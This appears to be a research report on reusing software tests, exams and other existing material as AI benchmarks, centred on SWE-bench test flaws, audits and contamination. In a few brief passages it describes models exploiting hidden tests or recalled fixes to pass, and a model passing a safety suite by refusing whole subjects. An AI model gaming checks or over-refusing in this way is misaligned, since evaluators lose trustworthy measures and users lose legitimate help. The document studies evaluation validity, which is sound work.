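# Reusing Software Tests, Professional Exams, Moderation Records and Preference Data as AI Evaluations

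## What changes when existing material becomes an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a rule for marking its answers, usually with one score that sums up the marks. Researchers write some of these tasks from scratch, but very often they reuse material made for another purpose, such as software tests, licensing exams for doctors and lawyers, content moderators' decisions, or the human preferences that companies collect to train their models. Material used this way is a reused artifact. People use its results to answer a different question from the one it was originally used to answer.

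A user of Sphinx, a program that produces documentation pages for Python code, reported that one of its extensions formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A developer fixed the fault, and the project's tests passed. The report and the tests later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from problem reports on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. The researchers' own model, SWE-Llama, edited the right function, but the new code behaved as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that checks the documentation Sphinx produces with the setting off.

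When a change fails a correct test in the Sphinx project, it means the change should not be accepted yet. SWE-bench scores the same failure as a zero for the model, and uses a few thousand such zeros and ones to judge how well the model can program. Developers do not write tests to measure programming skill. *Submitting patches*, the contributor guide for the web framework Django, asks for a test with every fix, to confirm the corrected behaviour and to stop the fault from coming back.

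### From the material to the claim

Turning the project's tests into a claim about a model takes six steps: selecting the material, filtering it, writing the prompt, choosing a grader, averaging the scores and stating the claim. Each step can lose something the original setting had or add something it lacked.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. They took them from 12 popular Python projects, because popular projects tend to be better maintained and have better tests. This choice already leaves out private company code, neglected projects and every other programming language.

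The researchers then kept only pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after the developer's fix and kept cases with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. They also dropped cases whose tests call functions introduced by the fix itself, since nobody could guess the names. That left 2,294 tasks, roughly one pull request in forty. Because every remaining task is one that a test can check, the benchmark excludes changes that only make code easier to read. It also excludes reports that the maintainers sensibly declined to act on. For a later subset, SWE-bench Verified, human engineers also removed vague reports and overly strict tests, as *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) outlines.

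The prompt replaces the situation in which the developer worked. A developer can ask the reporter what went wrong and may have known the project for years. The model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. Models in 2023 could not read that much, so the researchers had to pick which files to show. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a standard search method picked the files, and 4.8% when the prompt contained the files that the human fix had edited. The scores are out of date, but they show that changing the prompt can more than double the result with the same model and the same tests. Where no issue report exists, someone has to write the task text, and that text can reveal too much. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a training collection in which a model writes the text with the developer's solution in view, so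 the collection's makers had to screen for descriptions that give the solution away.

A grader turns the model's output into a mark. It can be a test suite, an answer key, a person or another model. SWE-bench requires the output to pass all the fail-to-pass tests and all the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and must still pass. A grader can err by passing a wrong output (a false accept) or failing a right one (a false reject). In a software project, a reviewer can catch some of both errors by reading the change as well as the test results. SWE-bench has no such reviewer. Jimenez and colleagues concede that tests alone are not enough, since they often found model-written code less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. SWE-bench also requires the answer to be a patch file, a strict format that lists the lines to add and remove. In the 2023 runs with the standard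 search method, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code, and the rest scored zero regardless of the quality of the idea behind them.

The SWE-bench score is the percentage of tasks that a model resolves, so every task counts equally, whether the human fix changed a couple of lines or several thousand. Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, so it determines more than a third of the score. It has that weight because the project happened to have many suitable pull requests, not because anyone decided that Django should count for a third of programming ability.

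Broader claims about a model's score need more support. "The model resolved 40% of these tasks" is safe. "The model can fix reported bugs in Python projects" needs more support, and "the model can do a software engineer's job" needs much more. The step from performance on test items to performance in real use is called extrapolation, and the grader does not check it. Jimenez and colleagues write that advances on their benchmark represent "steps towards LMs that are more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". That may well be true, but it goes far beyond what a model shows by completing a task about a formatting option in Sphinx.

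### Four kinds of material, and why people reuse them

A project's developers write software tests to decide whether to accept a change. The tests evaluate that change in one codebase at one time, not the ability of its author.

Licensing bodies and the experts they appoint produce professional exams to decide whether a candidate may practise. The candidates are people, nearly all of whom have trained for years before taking the exam.

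Each moderation record concerns a user's post on an online platform, where staff, contractors or volunteers decide whether the post breaks the platform's rules and what to do about it. An evaluation may use these records to test whether a model reaches the same verdict as the moderators, or as a source of prompts to test how the model behaves.

Preference data comes from paid annotators or ordinary users who see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. Developers collect these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score used to train a chatbot. Each label records which reply one person chose, and both replies may have been bad.

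The practice is older than language models. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset. The historian Joanna Radin has traced how this dataset moved from medical research into machine learning. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a toy exercise for classification programs.

One good reason to reuse existing material is cost. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to dataset development, calls building a dataset from scratch a potentially tedious process. GitHub already holds more material than any research budget could commission. *SWE-rebench V2* counts 29.5 million pull requests, 8.6 million of them with tests. The labels are also free, because the tests, answer key, moderator's decision or annotator's choice already exist.

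Realism is perhaps the better argument for reuse. The issues in SWE-bench come from people who wanted their software to work, and the human fixes edit 33 lines on average, often in more than one place. Earlier coding benchmarks mostly posed self-contained puzzles with solutions a few lines long. New issues also keep appearing, so an evaluator can pick ones that arose after a model's training ended. Exams also let evaluators compare a model with humans, because they come with a pass mark and the results of a norm group, the people whose scores serve as a reference. A new benchmark has neither unless its makers pay for them.

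The SWE-bench method has spread. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) lists versions with 1,797 Java tasks, 150 C# tasks and 619 tasks that involve images. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) adds newer benchmarks with longer and harder tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer.

### What a score is supposed to measure

The vocabulary for judging such scores comes from psychological testing. Psychological tests and AI benchmarks have much the same structure, but the theory of validity is far more developed for psychological tests, as *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out.

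A construct is the quality that a score is meant to reflect, such as coding ability or harmlessness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a model's capability is a construct because it can't be measured directly, unlike a person's height, which a tape measure gives.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given construct. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of a puzzle website that ranks its players against chief executives by how fast they finish a sudoku. If speed at sudoku is not what anyone means by intelligence, the ranking has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence, though it can still be a good measure of speed at sudoku.

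Scores can mislead in two main ways. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test covers too little of what it is said to measure. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, cites a medical example in which high scores on exam questions did not predict how well models performed on real clinical records. Unlike patient files, exam questions usually present the relevant facts in one tidy paragraph.

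Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. The patch format above is a small example. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger one, based on results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. A model might therefore look less biased simply because it had become better at reasoning. In some cases, benchmarks that shared an answer format or task structure also agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

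Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It adds irrelevant variance, since a memorised answer raises the score without improving the ability being tested. Reused artifacts are especially vulnerable because many were public long before anyone considered using them as evaluations. The Sphinx fix, for instance, has been on GitHub since the maintainers merged it. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, commercial developers often do not disclose where their training data comes from. This is one reason benchmark makers keep part of their material private. Bean and colleagues call contamination "basically inevitable at this point", even if no one deliberately trains on test sets, because the training collections are too large to clean thoroughly.

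Professional bodies in testing, including the American Educational Research Association, jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition). Specialists in this tradition treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so they avoid calling a test "valid" without saying for what. A mathematics test may be excellent for placing pupils in the right course, but that is no evidence that it can be used to judge their teachers. Likewise, a licensing exam or test suite needs new evidence of validity when it becomes an AI evaluation, although some of the evidence from its original use may still be relevant.

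### How common reuse is

The best count comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They then answered a fixed list of questions about every paper. Two people coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

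Bean and colleagues describe one of their figures in two conflicting ways. In their results, they report that 38.2% of the benchmarks used "human exams and other pre-existing sources" and that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. In their recommendations, they give 38.2% as the share that reuses data "from previous benchmarks or human exams". The first description fits the other numbers better. A benchmark can draw on several sources and the overlap is unknown, so if the first description is correct, the share with at least one kind of reuse is between 43% and 81%. Moderation records and preference data presumably fall under "other pre-existing sources".

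Reuse would matter less if benchmark authors selected from the old material with the new construct in mind. But more than a quarter of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was at hand. The review is inconsistent about the exact share. Its results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part, while its recommendations give 27.0% as the total.

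Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for teenagers that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are manageable by hand because the contest is meant to test mathematical ideas. They argue that scores on a benchmark that reuses these questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggled. Keeping the numbers manageable spares students arithmetic that is irrelevant to the contest, but it may hide a model's weakness that can't be detected from the score alone.

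Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was said to measure. Even an untested argument that the tasks came from real coding work counted as evidence.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to label 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluations, 5,734 of them from the first eight months of 2026. Of those 2026 papers, 79.0% used material that people wrote or that came from real-world records, compared with 86.3% in the same months of 2024. The labels do not separate reused material from newly written material, and the decline is small enough that labelling errors could explain it. Grading changed more clearly, with the share of papers that score a model by running its code or checking the state of its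 environment rising from 16.9% to 28.4%.

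## Why do a software project's own tests misgrade AI patches?

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests on it, which looks like the most objective method because a test either passes or fails and nobody has to judge the answer. These are regression tests, which developers re-run after each change to check whether it broke something that used to work. Whoever fixes a bug usually adds a test for it, so the suite grows to cover faults the project has already had.

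The person writing a project's test already knows the solution, often because they have just written it. They need a test that fails on the old code, passes on the new code and fails again if a later developer accidentally breaks the same behaviour. They can refer to a new function by name, since they chose the name, and skip an unusual input if they know their code handles it. The test doesn't need to accept other solutions, since the project will merge only one, and somebody can edit the test if it later proves too strict.

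When a benchmark reuses a project's test, the test has to pass every correct solution that a model might write and fail every incorrect one, including solutions that its author never imagined. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the developers' tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a patch that passes may still be wrong. However, many correct patches fail these tests, so passing isn't strictly necessary either.

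### From a resolved issue to a hidden test

When SWE-bench turns a pull request into a task, the developer's fix becomes the reference patch (also called the gold patch), which proves that the task has a solution. The tests stay hidden until the model has finished. The benchmark's software then adds the developer's changes to the test files and runs those files.

Often only one test checks the fix itself. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of the tasks have at least two of these "fail-to-pass" tests, which leaves 60% with just one. A median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works.

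Hiding the tests prevents a model from writing code that does nothing but satisfy them, but it also hides any decision that the developers recorded only in the tests. In one task, scikit-learn-14520, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. One reasonable response is to make the option work. The maintainers chose to retire it instead, and their test requires a warning with specific wording, including the version in which the option will be removed. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees.

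### How Verified shrank from 1,699 tasks to 500

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) used the scikit-learn case to explain why the benchmark needed cleaning. OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks picked at random from the benchmark's 2,294. Three developers reviewed each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue text was and how badly the fail-to-pass tests would misgrade valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

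The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue text and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, which left about 540. From these, it selected as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the rest of the 500 places at random.

A rule that lets any one of three reviewers remove a task will also remove sound tasks. If each reviewer independently flagged a sound task by mistake one time in ten, the rule would discard 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably overzealous, so 61.1% likely overstates the share of SWE-bench tasks with unfair tests. Unfair tests were still a real problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o model resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would not have happened if the filter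 had only removed hard tasks.

However, the review focused on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task on this question, but they could report tests that would accept bad solutions only in a free-text box for other major problems. Verified therefore went into use without a systematic check for false accepts.

### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures could have come from the models or from the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any fault they raised.

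Task pylint-4551 concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and comes with a program for drawing diagrams of it. Python lets programmers note the type of a value, for example that `a` should be text. A user complained that the diagrams ignored these notes and asked to see something like `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports by name at the top but the user's issue never mentions. If a model puts the same logic somewhere else or gives its function another name, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in that file, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

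Jimenez and colleagues had a filter for tasks of this sort, but it missed this one. Three reviewers must have missed it too, since a single severe rating would have removed the task from Verified.

In sympy-18199, the tests check for fixes that the prompt doesn't mention. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, because both remainders are zero. A user reported that the function misses this solution when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other reported problems. The benchmark's prompt contains only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem described in the prompt and then failed the tests for the other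 two.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Narrow tests like Pylint's, which enforce details of one implementation, affected 35.5% of the tasks. Wide tests like SymPy's, which check behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, affected another 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) misquotes this figure as showing that nearly 60% of SWE-bench Verified's tests are flawed. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks and keep failing the faulty ones, so any sample of their failures will contain a high proportion of faulty tasks. The 82 tasks found to be faulty make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside its sample.

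Even 16.4% is large compared with the one or two points that separate the top models. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, close to the 80.9% the best model had reached. Models do pass some of these tasks, though, partly because they memorized the original fixes during training.

An audit of failures also can't reveal tests that are too easy to pass. When a wrong patch passes, the task is recorded as a success, and OpenAI had left successes out of its sample.

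### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-bench task, from the charting library Seaborn, asks for a curve-fitting function that handles missing values in its two inputs, x and y. An IBM agent (a model with software that lets it read and edit files and run code) wrote a patch that dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the lengths differed. The patch passed the developers' test, which has missing values in both inputs, but it fails when only x has them.

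*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used tests written by a language model to find wrong patches that the projects' own tests had passed. The researchers gave GPT-4o the issue, the developers' test changes and an outline of the codebase, and had it choose the file, then the function, then the lines where a new test should go. It wrote dozens of candidate tests for each task. The researchers ran these on the reference patch and on the agents' patches that had already passed. Wherever the results differed, two of them read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and on those tasks 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong.

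They also found a fault in the short program that SWE-bench uses to extract test results from a printed log. The program searches for test names, and when an entry ran over two lines, it sometimes mistook a line of description for the name. Correcting this changed the records of 271 Verified tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes. With both corrections, they identified 345 such patches across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The top two agents on Verified, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, ended up tied at 53.6%. The software around the tests can also decay. Guan and colleagues re-ran the developers' tests on 523 tasks from three benchmarks in the family and had to remove 34 tasks because their tests no longer passed and failed when they should.

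SWE-bench also skips most of a project's tests, because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025). The skipped tests are there to catch accidental damage elsewhere in the program. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* tested 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed on Verified, against every test file in the project. After unstable tests and tests of code style were excluded, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. In one Django task, an agent called CodeStory wrote code to save session data in an old format, but Django's existing function for reading that format couldn't read the result. Django had a test for this, in a file that the pull request hadn't changed.

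Next they looked for errors that even the full suite misses. They built PatchDiff, a tool that finds functions affected by a patch and shows a language model both the agent's version and the reference version. The model then tries to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. To screen out unstable results, the tool runs each test 20 times on both versions. It found differences in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 patches.

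A difference in behaviour is not always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be right, and could not tell for the other 51, about two-thirds of the sample. One of the wrong patches was for a bug reported by a SymPy user, who had turned off automatic simplification and then got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when creating an ordinary point. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off, so the program now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting only the certain errors and assuming that the sample is typical, and that this inflates the three agents' scores by a little over six percentage points on average.

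In SWE-ABS, a more aggressive attempt, Yu and colleagues identified the lines of code the reference patch affects and had GPT-5 write tests that run those lines. A test can run a line without detecting a mistake in it, so GPT-5 also wrote mutants, which are versions of the reference patch with a subtle fault that still pass the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the reference. When a faulty mutant passed the new tests too, GPT-5 wrote a test to catch it, and when a harmless variant failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

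The researchers then ran the new suites on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new suites. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

The main example is django-10973, a task to change how Django gives a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new method puts the password in an environment variable, which Python requires to be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so it passes with or without the conversion. Twenty-five patches passed without the conversion, but they fail if the configured password is a number.

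These studies differ widely on how many passing patches are wrong. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests reject 105, or about 1%, while SWE-ABS rejects 19.8%. Because the patches are the same, the gap comes from how hard each team looked for errors and what it counted as an error, rather than from the agents that wrote the patches.

### Stronger tests make mistakes too

A model that sees the reference patch while writing tests can easily repeat the fault in the Pylint task, because its tests may require details that only the reference patch has. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 of their test suites by hand and found this fault in 53. They corrected those suites, and the figure of 2,184 reflects those corrections. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

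Even the lower figure depends on judgements about what each issue requires. According to the researchers' summary, the Django issue is a refactoring request that doesn't mention non-text passwords. A Django maintainer might well insist on the conversion to prevent a crash. But OpenAI counted the SymPy task as flawed because its tests check behaviour the prompt doesn't mention, and the stronger password test arguably does the same. Whether those 25 patches are false accepts depends on whether "correct" means doing what the issue describes or what a careful developer on the project would have done.

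*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well tests written by coding agents reject incorrect patches and accept correct ones. It used the official tests to label 82,579 patches for 619 tasks as correct or incorrect, after removing tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too closely tied to one solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol most often wrote tests that reproduced the original bug and judged every patch correctly, but it did so on only 9.2% of the tasks.

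One task involves Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignores it. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also requires an error when the setting is empty, which the official tests don't. The issue specifies neither the order nor the error, so it is hard to call either suite right.

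The text of an issue leaves a lot of behaviour unspecified, which is probably also why Wang and colleagues could not decide about 51 of their 77 patches. Better tests would have caught the Seaborn error, but where the issue doesn't specify the behaviour, any test has to either add a requirement of its own or leave that behaviour unchecked.

Narrow and wide tests make models look worse than they are, weak tests make them look better, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The errors also affect some agents more than others. LearnByInteract and OpenHands, two of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied, were 7.2 points apart on Verified, but 2.2 points apart without the patches that behaved differently from the reference.

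### SWE-Bench Pro and its two audits

One response to vague issues is to add the missing details. The data company Scale AI did this in its harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, for tasks that a filter like Verified's would have discarded. According to Scale Labs, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the reference patches change 107 lines in four files on average. Reviewers clarified the issues and added a list of requirements to each one, which *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) compares to the specification an engineer would work from. In principle, this deals with the Pylint problem, because the list can include the name that the tests use.

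OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. By July, it had audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and no longer recommended it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated July 8 by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks after checking the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. Two separate reviews then covered those tasks. In one, AI agents repeatedly explored the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing any of the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

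OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. The first is overly strict tests, which it called narrow tests in February. The second is underspecified prompts, which omit something that the tests require and a model could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had called this fault wide tests. The third is low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes through, and the fourth is misleading prompts, which contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

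Models can pass some tasks even when they are broken. The best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen to 80.3%, but the reviewers accepted only 66% to 73% of the tasks as sound, so models must have been passing many of the broken ones. Weak tests, good guesses or memorized solutions could explain this. OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for evaluation.

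An independent auditor had warned against the switch the day after OpenAI first recommended it. The auditor reviewed 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task, from the online forum program NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. The auditor guesses that the developers had only updated existing tests to suit a changed function. If so, the tests would fail on the old code and pass on the new code because the function had changed, which would satisfy the fail-to-pass rule without testing the new feature.

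The auditor also found a task in which a correct solution must fail. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". The tests from that time require the wrong answer. Given the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain it, the operator must return "false" to pass. Flipt's developers later fixed the operator, but the benchmark still has the old tests.

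OpenAI and the independent auditor disagree about which fault is the most common, probably in part because they chose tasks differently. The auditor sampled tasks at random, while OpenAI's reviewers saw only those flagged by the filter, which relied partly on records of failed attempts. The filter was less likely to flag a lenient test than a strict one, because lenient tests produce passes rather than failures. OpenAI did not further review the 445 tasks that the filter left unflagged.

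How many tasks count as lenient also depends on the definition. The auditor complained that the added requirements often go far beyond what the tests check. Anyone who compares the tests with those requirements will find untested items in nearly every task and can call each of those tasks lenient. OpenAI's category concerns the requested feature, and its percentages count only each task's main fault, so a task that is both too strict and too lenient may be counted only as strict. Even within OpenAI's audit, the share of low-coverage tests more than doubled when people did the labelling instead of agents.

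Yu and colleagues provide some outside support for the auditor. They also applied SWE-ABS to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and the agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. SWE-Bench Pro's tests were no better at catching wrong patches, even though the benchmark was much harder for those agents.

### Regression suites for models

Companies that build products on AI models keep regression suites for the models too. Each suite is a fixed set of prompts with a check for each answer, and developers run it whenever they change the model, its instructions or the software around it. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* advises teams to permanently add a new evaluation to the suite after every incident in a live product. Its example comes from an insurer whose customers can look up a claim's status, and the evaluation's file name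 suggests that it checks for personal data in the system's logs.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes these suites from capability evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do well, and should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. A regression evaluation checks whether the agent can still do what it used to do, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. Once an agent passes nearly all of a capability evaluation, the tasks can "graduate" into the regression suite to catch any decline. SWE-bench does the reverse, using material from regression testing to measure capability.

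Passing a regression suite shows that known failures have not come back, at least on those prompts. It is weak evidence of how capable or safe the model is, because each prompt records a failure that somebody noticed, and the developers have since changed the system until it passed. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is sensible for catching breakage. But these tasks are not a random sample of what users ask, so passing them all doesn't put a limit on how often the model fails in use. Even with a random sample of 40 prompts, passing every one would only give 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 7% of requests.

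A single pass can also be luck, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, Anthropic calculates. Anthropic recommends measuring how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts if people rely on the product every day.

Test suites built from past failures also tend to be lopsided. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it needed questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have looked perfect. A safety suite made up only of prompts that once drew harmful answers has the same weakness, because a model could pass it by refusing to discuss those subjects at all.

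## What does a rising pass rate on a project's tests show?

OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark came out in August 2024. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, because the best models' scores have little room to rise.

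The rise has three main possible explanations. Models may have become better at fixing software, they may have seen more of the answers, or they may have become better at passing this kind of test without producing code that is equally useful to the project. All three can be true at once.

Better agent software also raises scores. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom setup. But Vals AI ran nearly every model with the same agent, which offers only a command line, and scores still rose from 69.0% for GPT-5 to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5.

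### Exposure to the answers

OpenAI looked for contamination in three models by having GPT-5 prompt them. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw information about the task out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its approach after each turn and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

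All three models reproduced some task material. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the task description, the new rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the reference patch's new condition exactly. The partial description suggests most of that condition, but not the check for a missing password.

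The third example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix existed. GPT-5's question had also described the purpose of the change. Opus 4.5 had clearly memorized the old code, but it may not have been trained on the fix.

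OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that gave strong results, so the probe can't show how much contamination raised the scores. A model may also fail to use an answer it can recite when questioned. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

In one task, django-14725, recalled information did help a model pass. The goal was to let people edit existing records through a form without adding new ones. The tests require an option called `edit_only`, but the prompt doesn't include that name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1) and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's public release notes describe the parameter, and this information is useful to anyone who works with Django. A developer who knew later versions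 could also have used the right name, but one working on the issue when it was new would have had to invent a name and would probably have failed the test.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity helps. Experts first revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied. They judged that every model tested showed clear recall on more than 65% of Verified's tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer can sometimes guess.

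They then disguised the projects without changing how the programs behaved. They consistently renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote the issue and the code near the bug. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks that the researchers had picked for strong signs of recall. Renaming alone caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue caused almost none.

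Unfamiliar names might make code harder to work with even for someone who had never seen it before. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that had appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27%, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the drop on Verified came from lost familiarity. But GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified, and a quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, so random variation could have masked a similar drop here.

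*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review which found that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the issue text or comments contained a solution. The reviewers regarded this as a leak, but Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. Brand and Denain have the stronger argument if the pass rate is meant to measure how well a model resolves bug reports as users write them, but these tasks are too easy if it is meant to measure whether the model can find the solution itself.

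### Does exposure explain the rise?

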